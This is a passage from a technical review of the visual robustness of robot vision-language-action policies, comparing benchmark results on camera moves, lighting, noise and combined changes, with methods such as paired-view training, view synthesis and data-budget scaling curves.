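| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | +19.8 | +0.3 |
| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | +10.2 | −1.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | +45.3 | −1.0 |
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | +32.8 | −2.2 |

Training on one family of changes usually helped a lot with that family, but its average effect on the other families was negative in eight of the ten cases. Camera tuning lowered success under sensor noise for four of the five models, and noise tuning lowered success with a moved camera for three. The noise tests include blur, and Mintun and colleagues found that training image classifiers on shifted pictures helped with motion blur. If camera tuning had a similar benefit here, it was too small to offset the losses.

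General forgetting of the tasks explains only part of the decline. Under unchanged test conditions, success fell by at most 3.8 points for every tuned model except NORA-1.5 after camera tuning. After subtracting this loss, Xu and colleagues still found that nine of the ten tuned models did worse on at least one family. That criterion is weak, because success on one of six families could easily fall by chance. There was also no version tuned for equally long on unchanged images, so these figures are not quite transfer scores. They still make large positive transfer from camera or noise tuning unlikely, at least when only the image-processing part is adjusted.

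For all five models, tuning on the full mixture of changes gave a higher overall gain than tuning on one family, although each model still got worse at something. Methods meant to preserve the original features were unreliable. With one of them, X-VLA's average result on the other families went from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.2, but OpenVLA-OFT's went from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 23.1.

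It is useful to test a model before tuning it, because it may already handle the change. InternVLA-A1.5 already succeeded 81% of the time with a moved camera, and camera tuning lowered its overall success from 83.7% to 79.5%.

### The newest models

Models from 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus than most of the original ten. *E0.5* (2026) succeeded in 88.8% of episodes without training on the benchmark's changes. It scored highest under new lighting and lowest when the robot's starting pose or the camera changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern with ABot-M0, as did *PLaW-VLA* (2026) with its own model. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses actions in a coordinate frame that depends on the current observation, which helped most with moved cameras and new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) handles new starting poses unusually well but has trouble with moved cameras.

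*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the most extreme contrast between visual changes. New lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise each lowered its model's success rate by less than 2 points, while moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), however, the model succeeded more often after a camera move than under new lighting.

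| Source of the result | Lighting | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E0.5* | 98.5% | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 98.3% | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| *RoboSeed* (ABot-M0) | 94.9% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 93.1% | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* | 87.0% | 9.8% | – |
| *ΔWAM* | 86.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 53.5% | 77.2% | 68.4% |

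Among these seven models, the rank correlation between lighting and camera success is only about 0.36, but it rises to 0.83 without *Leap-VLA*. The correlation depends too heavily on one model to be used for predicting camera robustness from a lighting test. According to the *Leap-VLA* paper, the policy relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. If so, a policy can be robust to camera moves without being robust to lighting changes.

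Changes to a model's design can also affect the two families together or separately. *Robust-WAM* (2026) trains a model to predict the meaningful content of future images. In one model, this raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points with a moved camera, 11.3 under new lighting and 10.3 with new backgrounds, but did not help when the robot started in a new state. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) also added a prediction task to training. Three versions raised the success rate with a moved camera by 7 to 10 points. Under new lighting, their success rates stayed within about 1.5 points of the baseline's 96%, which left little room for improvement.

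*ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a model that succeeded 86.7% of the time on LIBERO-Plus without training on it, but only 58.1% of the time with a moved camera. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's varied demonstrations raised camera success to 95.4% and overall success by 5.3 points. The camera gain is large enough to account for all of the overall gain, so the other six families of changes together gained essentially nothing. For a model this strong, it makes sense to collect varied camera views first and to check whether more lighting or background data is needed at all.

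### What pre-training contributes

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their pre-training. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) compares versions of one model with and without pre-training on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots. Pre-training helped more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. It also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On one benchmark, the pre-trained version succeeded 54.3% of the time after five demonstrations per task, while the version without pre-training succeeded 50.8% of the time after ten.

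A pre-trained model that performs well when the camera is moved has not necessarily transferred robustness from another kind of visual change. Large robot collections combine recordings from many laboratories with different camera positions, so the model may have been trained on varied viewpoints before fine-tuning. *ZimaBlue* attributes its own model's weakness with moved cameras to limited variety in the pre-training data. Anyone choosing a pre-trained model would benefit from checking which visual changes its data included, as well as how much data there was.

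Videos of people can help too, even without any record of robot movements. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a model learned from robot recordings and first-person human videos to predict how a scene would look a moment later. As the amount of human video increased from 0 to 1,500 hours, success on LIBERO-Plus rose steadily, while success on the unchanged tasks stayed nearly the same.

Adding unfiltered human video from another collection gave worse results than using no human video. Clips with a steady picture and a visible hand gave better results, but only a quarter of the footage met both conditions. With the number of clips held fixed, choosing more varied scenes or objects did not consistently help. Adding visual variety alone therefore does not reliably make a policy robust.

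### Results on real robots

High scores under changed lighting and backgrounds in simulation don't guarantee success in a real room. *Ego Guidance* compared its model with π0.5, a successor to π0, on a real two-armed robot. One task was to move a cucumber between plates, and the other was to pass a flower between the robot's hands and put it in a vase. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Test | Cucumber, π0.5 | Cucumber, *Ego Guidance* | Flower, π0.5 | Flower, *Ego Guidance* |
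|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Dim light with changing colours | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Checked tablecloth | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Similar object beside the target | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The *Ego Guidance* model did slightly better than π0.5 with the cucumber and the same or worse with the flower, but ten trials are too few to rank the two models. The tablecloth cut successes with the flower from nine to two for π0.5, despite its extensive robot pre-training, and from eight to two for the *Ego Guidance* model. Drops that large are hard to attribute to chance, even with so few trials.

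*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that new lighting lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Plus by only 0.8 points. On a real robot, coloured light that changed 1.5 times a second reduced its successes from 18 in 20 trials to 12. This test was harsher, and the robot and tasks were different. Even so, good results in simulation are not a reason for a team to skip its own lighting tests.

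The distractors were also harder than random objects. The experimenters put a carrot beside the cucumber and extra flowers beside the flower, so a policy that ignores unrelated clutter could still fail if it couldn't tell similar objects apart.

Commercial developers often publish less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that its 2025 model's progress score fell slightly, from 0.83 in familiar conditions to 0.81 under visual changes. Because the paper gives a single score for visual changes, a buyer can't tell from it whether the robot would cope with a moved camera.

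Pre-training only the encoder on a very large scale doesn't remove the lighting problem either. CAIP, the encoder in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, learned from about 32,000 hours of human video paired with hand movements and 88 hours of robot data. The team kept it fixed and trained a new policy on top of it, using demonstrations recorded in ordinary light without distractors, then did the same with two other encoders. These are the average success rates over three tasks on a real robot with human-like hands.

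| Encoder | Nothing changed | Extra bulb casting shadows | Dimmed lights | Two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every condition, mostly because it started higher. It kept 53% to 65% of its original success rate, while Qwen3.5's encoder kept 62% to 79%. MVP had the second-highest success rate in ordinary conditions but lost most of it under all three changes. With the extra bulb, CAIP's success rate fell only from 100% to 94% at dispensing soap, but from 75% to 25% at turning on a lamp. No test used a moved camera.

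Few experiments test both lighting and camera position with the same policy on a real robot. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* reports one, using DAMI, a policy that is not a large pre-trained model and had only ten demonstrations per task. DAMI's robustness to dim light did not carry over to a change in camera angle. Dim light lowered its success from 98% to 92%, but turning the camera by about 13° lowered it to 22%.

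DAMI works from point clouds, which record the positions of surfaces in space. This may explain why dimming did so little harm, since a surface's shape doesn't depend on its brightness. But three-dimensional input did not protect the policy from a new viewpoint. The two kinds of robustness also had little in common across individual tasks. Pushing a cylinder was the only task that got worse in dim light, falling from ten successes to seven. Yet it held up best after the camera change, with eight successes, while placing an object and pressing a button failed every time.

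A much smaller camera change gave a better result in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly*. Their encoder, PACE, learns in simulation to relate changes in camera images and contact forces to the movement of the robot's joints. The idea is that the encoder should learn to disregard lighting and texture because they carry little information about how the joints have moved. On a real robot, a policy using PACE had to fit a gear between other gears, in 20 trials per condition. It succeeded every time under new lighting and with a new background, and 90% of the time after a 2 cm sideways camera shift. A policy that relied on separate software to locate the parts fell from 90% to 10% after the same shift.

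PACE's result with the shifted camera doesn't show that appearance training carries over to camera moves, because its training included cropped images, which imitate small camera shifts, as well as blurred and recoloured ones. Both of its cameras are also on the wrist, close to the parts being joined, and a force sensor helps once the parts touch.

Another part of PACE's training did help with several families at once. During pre-training, half of the encoder's features were hidden and it had to reconstruct the full set. Without this step, success fell by 20 to 30 points under each of the changes, including the camera shift and an error in the force sensor. Hiding features teaches the encoder not to depend on any single piece of information, even though it doesn't imitate any of those changes. Ding and colleagues' robot gained robustness to new tabletops and dim light from covered training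 images, perhaps for the same reason. PACE's robustness tests used one trained policy and one task, so the comparison is worth repeating on a large pre-trained model with a bigger camera move.

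## Training directly on viewpoints and lighting

Neither appearance training nor large-scale pre-training reliably protects a policy against a moved camera, so developers often have to address camera changes directly. They can train on several views, correct the image before it reaches the policy, or adjust the policy after the camera has moved. These methods can greatly raise success with a moved camera, but published tests rarely measure whether they also help with changes in lighting, textures or image noise.

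### Pairs of images of the same scene

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, train a policy on demonstrations and on pairs of still images at the same time. Many of the pairs show motionless scenes, so nobody has to steer the robot through a task to produce them. Some come from a simulator that only draws pictures and doesn't model physics, which makes variety cheap. The training combines five parts:

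1. The policy learns from demonstrations in the usual way.
2. For two images of the same state under different cameras, lights or clutter, training pulls the features z₁ and z₂ together by minimising ‖z₁ − z₂‖².
3. For two images of different states, training pushes the features apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5, by minimising max(0, 0.5 − ‖z₁ − z₂‖²). This applies even if the two images look alike.
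4. A small extra network estimates from the features how the camera moved between two views, and training reduces its error.
5. Another small network predicts where the important objects are in the image.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the five.

When the mug appears thirty pixels further right, parts 2 and 3 require matching features if the camera turned and different features if the mug moved. To tell these cases apart, the encoder must keep some information about where the camera is, and part 4 trains it to do so.

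On real robots, the method succeeded about 40 percentage points more often than plain imitation learning, averaged over tests with new views, lighting and distractors. The demonstrations already included some variety, because the team moved the cameras after every ten. The method also succeeded about 18 points more often than a version that used an image generator to create the new views, lights and distractors. The generator worked for camera rotations of around 30° but failed at larger ones.

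The pairs covered views, lighting and clutter together, so the main result doesn't establish whether training on one helped with another. An experiment with DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, gives better evidence. DROID has two outside views of each moment, so its pairs differ only in viewpoint. Compared with ordinary training on the same recordings, training on these pairs raised success with new views by 40 points and success with distractors by 20.

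That may be transfer from viewpoints to distractors, but the part of the method that locates objects could also be the cause. In a separate test, removing parts 4 and 5 lowered success with distractors by about 32 points. Training a policy without those parts, on pairs that differ only in viewpoint, would show more clearly whether robustness transfers. The same policy could also be tested in dim light.

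Robustness to new viewpoints also took a lot of data. With ten images of each state, increasing the number of static scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate on new viewpoints from 27% to 43%, or about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Yang, Finn and Sadigh suggest that robustness to viewpoint may require more varied data than robustness to lighting or distractors.

Doubling the number of images per state raised success more than doubling the number of scenes. With 10,000 scenes, going from 5 to 20 images per state raised success from 38% to 48%, or about 5 percentage points per doubling. Each doubling of the scenes added about 2.4 points.

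### The same action from two views

Matching features doesn't guarantee matching actions, because later layers can still respond to small differences. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* therefore compares the outputs that produce the actions. Its policy, a version of π0.5, refines random noise into a movement, much like a diffusion policy. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which specifies how to change the current values.

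For each training pair, the simulator returns to one moment of a demonstration and draws it from the usual camera and from a moved one. The network receives the same noisy movement with each image and outputs the velocities v₀ and v₁. If u is the correct velocity, training minimises

½‖v₀ − u‖² + ½‖v₁ − u‖² + λ‖v₀ − v₁‖².

The last term is the penalty that Huang and colleagues analysed. Both views have the same correct output here, so the penalty increases the loss from disagreement without changing the target. In the paper's implementation, disagreement counts about 2.8 times as much as it would without the penalty.

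The table gives success rates on LIBERO and on the camera tests of LIBERO-Plus. The policies had no wrist camera to fall back on.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Paired views, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Paired views, penalty applied to mismatched moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Training on moved views alone produced 63 points of the 70-point gain. The penalty added another 7.4 points, and the gain was similar in all three training runs. The last row shows the harm that Huang and colleagues' formula predicts when a penalty forces agreement between outputs that should differ. Recordings of separate attempts at a task are therefore not safe substitutes for true pairs.

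The team also left parts of the camera range out of the training pairs. The penalty still helped when the camera swung further around the scene, moved further away or turned more than in any pair. It hurt when the camera rose to 15°, although the pairs included a rise of 8°. With these restricted pairs, the penalty also lowered success from the usual camera position.

In a real-robot experiment, three cameras recorded each demonstration simultaneously. The policy then had to work from a single camera, placed in positions not used in training. The policy trained without the penalty succeeded in 48 of 90 trials, and the one trained with it succeeded in 67. From the three original camera positions, the two policies did about equally well, with 80 and 79 successes.

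These tests don't cover lighting or clutter, and the paper contains no claims about either. Training also recoloured the two images of each pair independently, so the penalty encouraged agreement across small colour changes as well as across views. If the policy did well in dim light, researchers would need to test a version trained without the recolouring to find out whether the camera views had helped.

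### Drawing the missing view

Many existing recordings come from a single camera, so they contain no paired views. *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (Tian, Wulfe and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to create the missing views. Its method, VISTA, replaces each training image with a generated picture of the same moment from a random camera position and leaves the recorded action unchanged. The generator, ZeroNVS, needs only one image to produce the new view.

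The table averages their simulated results. The small camera moves imitate drift or a knock, and the large ones take the camera up to 90° around the robot.

| Training images | Small moves, three tasks | Large moves, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original view only | 33% | 22% |
| Views redrawn from estimated depth | 45% | 19% |
| Views from ZeroNVS | 52% | 27% |
| Views from ZeroNVS tuned on robot scenes | – | 41% |
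| True views from the simulator | 68% | 79% |

Views generated by ZeroNVS gave about half the gain of direct training on the simulator's true views for small camera moves, but only a tenth for large ones. Fine-tuning ZeroNVS on images of other robot tasks raised the figure for large moves to a third. Poor images can do harm, since an older generator, PixelNeRF, lowered average success with small moves from 33% to 20%. Generated views are therefore a reasonable precaution against small camera moves but a poor substitute for real recordings from very different viewpoints.

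*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the policy unchanged and redraws each incoming image as the training camera would have seen it. The redrawing takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough to run while the robot moves. The user has to measure the positions of both the training camera and the new one.

With the main camera moved by up to 15 cm and 60°, π0.5 succeeded 69.9% of the time without correction and 94.5% with it. Fine-tuning π0.5 on many camera views gave a success rate of 87.2%. The correction depends on how well the network redraws the camera images. On the longest tasks in simulation, a network trained only on real indoor videos lowered success from 49.0% to 33.2%, while one tuned on simulated scenes raised it to 88.6%. With real cameras, the untuned network worked well on four tasks.

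Heo and colleagues also found that robustness to viewpoint can fail to carry over to other tasks and other cameras. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on varied views of one task, its success rate from new views fell on the other nine tasks. GeoAware-VLA, a policy whose encoder extracts three-dimensional structure, succeeded 82.9% of the time on the longest tasks when the main camera moved but only 5.2% when the wrist camera moved. Viewpoint data should therefore cover every task and camera that matters.

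The simulated tests of VISTA and AnyCamVLA changed only the camera. There is little reason to expect AnyCamVLA to help in dim light, because it doesn't change the policy and a faithful redrawing of a dim scene is still dim. VISTA might help slightly if flaws in its generated images train the policy to tolerate small changes in appearance, but this is a guess.

### Telling the policy where the camera is

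*Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* gives the policy the camera's position and leaves the image as it is. Each pixel gets six extra numbers that describe its line of sight:

(d, p × d),

where d is the direction of the line and p is any point on it, such as the centre of the camera. In the pinhole example, moving the camera 5 cm left leaves d unchanged for every pixel but changes p × d. The network therefore has the information it needs to correct the 5 cm error.

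Three kinds of policy learned six simulated tasks from many camera positions, with and without numbers describing the camera's position. The numbers raised average success for the three kinds of policy from 25% to 35%, from 17% to 28% and from 31% to 43%. In a separate test, policies without them needed several times as many training cameras to reach the same success rate. The numbers brought no visible benefit when compressed into a single input to the network.

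Without camera information, a policy can still work out the camera's position from the table and floor. Another version of the tasks made these landmarks unreliable by varying the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor. The policy without camera information then did worse on all six tasks, and adding the information helped most in this version.

Training on many camera positions may therefore make a policy depend more on its background. The experiment moved the table without recolouring it, but an unfamiliar tablecloth could hide the same landmarks. The earlier table of predictions lists no effect of camera training on robustness to new textures, but this result suggests there could be a loss. Anyone who adds camera views should also repeat their tests with new tabletops.

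### Small adjustments after the camera has moved

If a camera has moved and will stay in its new position, the policy only has to learn that one view. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adjust π0.5 with a single new demonstration per task. Their smallest adjustment changes each visual feature f to

(1 + γ)f + β,

using the same γ and β for that feature everywhere in the image. With 2,048 features, that makes 4,096 adjustable numbers. A larger version adjusts the layers of the encoder, using 4.7 million numbers.

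| Adjustment to π0.5 | Moved camera | New lighting | New textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Scale and shift the features | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Adjust the encoder | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| Adjust the whole model (467 million numbers) | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

If the results in the other three columns also came from the policies adjusted to a new camera, then camera training had little effect on performance under changes in lighting, textures or noise. The paper does not say whether they did, and the team may have adjusted a separate copy for each kind of change. The starting rates were also so high that they could hardly improve, though a large drop would have been obvious.

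The pinhole example suggests why such a small adjustment might work. If the camera moves 5 cm sideways, the policy misses every object at a given distance by the same 5 cm, so adding a constant to the relevant features could remove most of the error. If this is why the adjustment works, it would suit only that camera position, and moving the camera again would require another demonstration.

One demonstration per task from the new camera view can help more than thousands from other views. OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus's varied demonstrations, succeeded 65.2% of the time with these new cameras and 42.1% after the largest camera moves. The same model with an adjusted encoder and one demonstration per task from the new view reached 88.0%.

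Yang, Ze and Xu (2023), in *MoVie*, manage without any new demonstration or reward. Their method needs a policy that includes a prediction model, which takes the current features and an action and predicts the next features. After the camera moves, the adaptation works as follows:

1. The software freezes the prediction model, which learned from the original view.
2. It adds layers near the start of the encoder that can shift, rotate and stretch what passes through them.
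3. As the robot acts, the software compares the predicted features with those of the next image.
4. It adjusts the encoder and the added layers to reduce the difference, ‖d(h(oₜ), aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁)‖, where h is the encoder, d the prediction model, o an image and a an action.

The frozen model predicts well only when the features behave as they did in training. Reducing its error therefore pushes the encoder to turn images from the new view into features like those it produced in training, which the rest of the policy can use.

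The tests covered a camera in a new place, a moving camera, a shaking camera and a new field of view, all in simulation. Average success rose from 28% to 52% on four robot-arm tasks and from 21% to 53% on three robot-hand tasks. On eleven control tasks, the average reward rose by a third. The gains varied widely between tasks. With the camera in a new place, success rose from 3% to 95% at reaching a target, but only from 5% to 6% at putting a peg in a box.

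Yang, Ze and Xu also tried a variant close to PAD, an earlier method that adapts policies to new appearances by learning to infer the action from successive images. When the view changed, the variant raised success on the arm tasks only from 28% to 32%, made no difference on the hand tasks and lowered the reward on the control tasks. A method that adapts well to new colours may therefore adapt poorly to new viewpoints. The tests don't show whether MoVie adapts poorly to new colours, because all four kinds of change involve the camera.

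The choice between these methods depends mostly on what a team can record or measure. A team that is still collecting demonstrations can mount two or three cameras and get true pairs at little extra cost. If the demonstrations already exist and the new camera's position is known, redrawing the image avoids retraining. A single new demonstration per task suits a camera that has moved once and will stay there. None of these methods reduces the need for lighting data.

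### Dividing a data budget

A team that has to prepare for several kinds of change must decide how many demonstrations to record for each. Zha and colleagues predict the gain from each kind with factored scaling curves. For a factor i, such as camera pose, the curve is

Φᵢ(n) = expected overall success after training on all the data for the other factors plus n demonstrations that vary i.

"Overall" means that the tests cover every factor, including those other than i. To draw the curve, the team trains policies with a few values of n, often just four, and fits a power law:

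Φᵢ(n) ≈ 1 − a(n + M)ᵇ,

where M is the number of demonstrations for the other factors, a is positive and b is negative. The failure rate therefore falls by the same proportion each time the dataset doubles.

Suppose a team has 150 demonstrations, 30 for each of five factors. The policy succeeds 50% of the time when trained without the camera demonstrations and 55% with them. The failure rate therefore fell from 50% to 45% as the dataset grew from 120 to 150, which gives a power-law exponent of b ≈ −0.47. With 100 more camera demonstrations, the curve predicts a failure rate of 0.45 × (250/150)^−0.47, or about 35%, so success would rise to about 65%. If the lighting demonstrations had raised success only from 53% to 55%, the same calculation would predict about 59% success with 100 more of them. The team should therefore record more camera demonstrations.

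Zha and colleagues usually draw one curve for a pair of factors, such as table texture and lighting, to save effort. They put the whole budget into the pair with the steepest predicted gain and split it evenly between the two factors. This gave the following success rates, averaged over five simulated tasks.

| Extra demonstrations | Equal numbers for every factor | Guided by the curves |
|---|---|---|
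| 20 | 48.1% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 55.4% | 66.9% |

Most of the 11.5-point advantage at 100 demonstrations came from two tasks. When the visual factors were varied, guided collection beat equal collection by 27 points at pulling a cube with a tool and by 17 at inserting a peg. The two did equally well at picking up a toy tomato. On real robots, guided collection beat the other strategies by up to 26 points, though each policy had only about 12 to 20 trials.

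The advantage shrank or disappeared when the team started with more data. With 300 initial peg-insertion demonstrations instead of 150, adding 100 demonstrations for the favoured pair gave 49.3% success, compared with 52.5% for equal collection. In another version of that task, with 480 initial demonstrations, success fell from 67.1% to 56.5% as the extra data for the favoured pair grew from 20 to 500 demonstrations.

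Zha and colleagues attribute such drops to saturation and noisy evaluation. But they tested each simulated policy over thousands of trials, which leaves an uncertainty of less than two points. Variation between training runs is a more likely source of noise, and it could also explain some of the smaller differences between strategies.

While data are scarce and one pair has a clearly larger predicted gain than the others, it is sensible to use the curves to decide what to collect, then redraw them after each round of collection. When the predicted gains are similar, spreading the budget across pairs is safer.

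### What the curves say about transfer

Because the curves measure overall success, they also count any improvement that camera data bring under changed lighting. This is an advantage over simply recording more of whatever the policy handles worst. But the curves don't show which factors improved. If the tests cover five factors equally, camera data could raise the overall rate by 4 points by raising success 20 points with moved cameras and changing nothing else, or by raising success 4 points on every factor, which would involve transfer.

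Averaging can hide losses too. A gain of 30 points with moved cameras and a loss of 10 under new lighting would also raise the overall rate by 4 points. The fitted formula can't represent a loss, because the curve always rises when b is below zero. And a joint curve for texture and lighting doesn't show which of the two helped.

A team can recover much of this information without any more robot trials by drawing a separate curve for each test:

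Φ(A→B)(n) = success on B after training on all the other data plus n demonstrations that vary A.

The rise from n = 0 is then close to a transfer score. Zha and colleagues already tested each simulated policy on every factor separately, so those results could be used to plot these curves. Their real-robot results could not, because those trials changed several factors at once.

The curve still differs from a true transfer score in two ways. The other data usually include demonstrations of B, so the curve measures what A adds to direct training and may understate the effect of A alone. The dataset also grows with n, so a fair comparison requires another copy of the policy trained with the same number of extra, unvaried demonstrations.

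### Predicting the gain from features

Running every policy on a real robot is the slowest part of drawing a curve. Zha and colleagues also tried replacing the success rate with a measure of how familiar the test images are to the policy. For each image x from the test conditions, they find the training image whose features φ point in the most similar direction:

similarity(x) = largest value over training images y of φ(x) · φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖).

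They rescale these values and average them over the test images. The method needs only the first image of each episode, so someone can arrange the scene and photograph it without running the robot. The team still has to train the policies for each curve.

On three simulated tasks, using feature similarity to guide data collection worked about as well as using measured success. With 20 extra demonstrations, the average success rate was 63% using similarity and 61% using measured success, compared with 53% for equal collection. With 100 extra, the rates were 67%, 69% and 64%, respectively. For π0 on a real robot, choosing by similarity gave the best pair of factors on two of three tasks.

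The predictor is less stable than it appears from these averages. On the cube-pulling task with 20 extra demonstrations, averaging over the five most similar training images instead of using only the closest one lowered success from 73.5% to 41.7%, below the 57.7% from equal collection. With 100 extra demonstrations, the same change raised success from 73.4% to 86.6%.

Feature similarity may also be misleading when the camera moves, because the new view can closely match a training image in which the object was somewhere else. This is less likely when the image is only dimmed. A team can therefore use feature similarity to shortlist lighting and texture data, but it should check camera changes with at least a few real trials.

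## When several changes occur at once

Most of the tests so far changed one thing at a time. But moving a robot to another room usually changes the tabletop, lighting and camera angle at once, so a developer also needs to know whether a policy that withstands two changes separately will withstand them together. Published results on this conflict.

### Three experiments that disagree

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three visual changes to six simulated control tasks: new colours on every object, video backgrounds and a moved camera. They trained reinforcement learning agents with one change or all three, tested them under the same conditions, and divided each score by the score without changes. If the three effects were independent, the share of the score kept under all three changes would equal the product of the shares kept under each one.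 It was lower in all 16 comparisons. In one, the agents kept 52% of their score with a moving camera, 91% with shifting colours and 83% with video backgrounds. The product is 39%, but the agents kept only 13% with all three changes.

These agents had to learn their tasks in a fixed number of steps while the changes were present. The result is therefore partly evidence that combined changes make learning harder, which isn't quite the same as making a trained policy fail.

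Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Factor World*, where they tested all 21 pairs of seven kinds of change. For 16 pairs, success under both changes was within 6% of success under the harder one alone. Success was higher than under the harder change alone for two pairs, distractors with new object textures and distractors with new lighting. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture alone, 55.6% when the background was also new, and 50.0% when there were new distractors instead.

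Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs in LIBERO-Plus, with 2,000 trials for each. Every pair was harder than independence predicts.

### Two measures of a combined effect

Let c be the clean success rate, a and b the success rates under each change alone, and j the joint rate, with both changes present. Xie and colleagues compare the joint rate with the lower single rate:

relative difference = (j − min(a, b)) / min(a, b).

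A value of zero means that adding the milder change does no further harm.

Fei and colleagues imagine four equally large sets of trials (no change, the first change, the second, and both) and look only at the successes. Their gap is the share of successes that had both changes, minus the product of the shares that had each one:

gap = j/T − (a + j)(b + j)/T², where T = c + a + b + j.

Most of the terms cancel when both parts are put over T², which leaves

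gap = (jc − ab)/T².

The gap is therefore negative exactly when jc < ab. Dividing both sides by c² gives j/c < (a/c)(b/c), which is the comparison Stone and colleagues made, applied here to two changes.

Suppose the joint rate equals the lower single rate, b. The top of the fraction becomes b(c − a), which is negative only if the first change raises success above the clean rate. Otherwise, a pair that scores zero on Xie and colleagues' measure can't have a negative gap.

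For example, if a policy succeeds 100% of the time with no visual change, 80% with one change and 50% with another, it should succeed 40% of the time with both changes if their effects are independent.

| Joint rate | Relative to the harder change alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | +0.013 |
| 45% | −10% | +0.007 |
| 38% | −24% | −0.003 |

At 45%, the two measures seem to disagree because the pair is harder than either change alone but easier than independence predicts. The LIBERO-Plus pairs fall outside the range where this happens, as these five show, so the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the conflict. The predictions use the model's clean rate of 97.1%.

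| Pair in LIBERO-Plus | Harder change alone | Predicted by independence | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Background and camera | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Lighting and camera | 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Sensor noise and camera | 57.3% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Camera and robot start | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

Across all 15 pairs, the joint success rate was 18% to 51% lower than the rate under the harder single change, and 3 to 13 points lower than the rate predicted if the two changes acted independently. The LIBERO-Plus results would look poor on either measure.

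Chance is also unlikely to explain the shortfalls. All 15 are significant at the 5% level when the test accounts for the fixed 2,000 trials behind each success count, provided that the trials are independent. Fei and colleagues' own test found no significant interaction for three pairs, all of which included lighting, but it used only the success counts, which overstates the uncertainty.

### What might explain the conflict

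Some of the *Factor World* pairs may still be consistent with independence. If the milder change alone reduces success by less than 6% of the clean rate, the joint rate expected under independence is within 6% of the rate under the harder change alone. The two real-robot pairs are also inconclusive. Under independence, the expected success rate is about 51% for a new table texture with a new background and 46% for a new table texture with new distractors. The measured rates were 55.6% and 50.0%, but with 36 trials each, they are uncertain by about 16 points either way.

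The severity of each change probably matters as well. Suppose a gripper tolerates an error of 2 cm, new lighting causes an error of 1 cm, and a moved camera causes an error of 1.5 cm in the same direction. The robot copes with each change alone but fails with both, because the errors add up to 2.5 cm. If each error were half as large, it would cope with both changes together. *Factor World* moved the camera by at most 7.5 cm along each axis, whereas many LIBERO-Plus changes swing it at least 15° around the scene.

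Stone and colleagues' results give this idea some support. When the changes varied during an episode, agents reached 51% to 74% of the score expected if their effects were independent at the easier level, but only 33% to 42% at the harder one. When the changes stayed fixed during each episode, the results showed no clear trend.

The policies were also trained very differently. Xie and colleagues trained theirs in up to 100 varied environments, so the tests combined new examples of kinds of change already seen in training. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO's standard demonstrations, which include none of this deliberate variety. Fei and colleagues could easily check whether that matters by running the same 15 pairs on the version they have already fine-tuned on varied demonstrations.

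The model and the tasks differed too. *Factor World* used a small network on three short tasks, while the LIBERO-Plus pairs come from a single large model. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It tested six vision-language-action models on the LIBERO tasks, again including OpenVLA-OFT. It changed the camera, lighting, robot start, image quality, arm control and instruction wording, first separately and then all at once, at three levels of severity. Each of the 400 test cases kept the same starting state and settings throughout.

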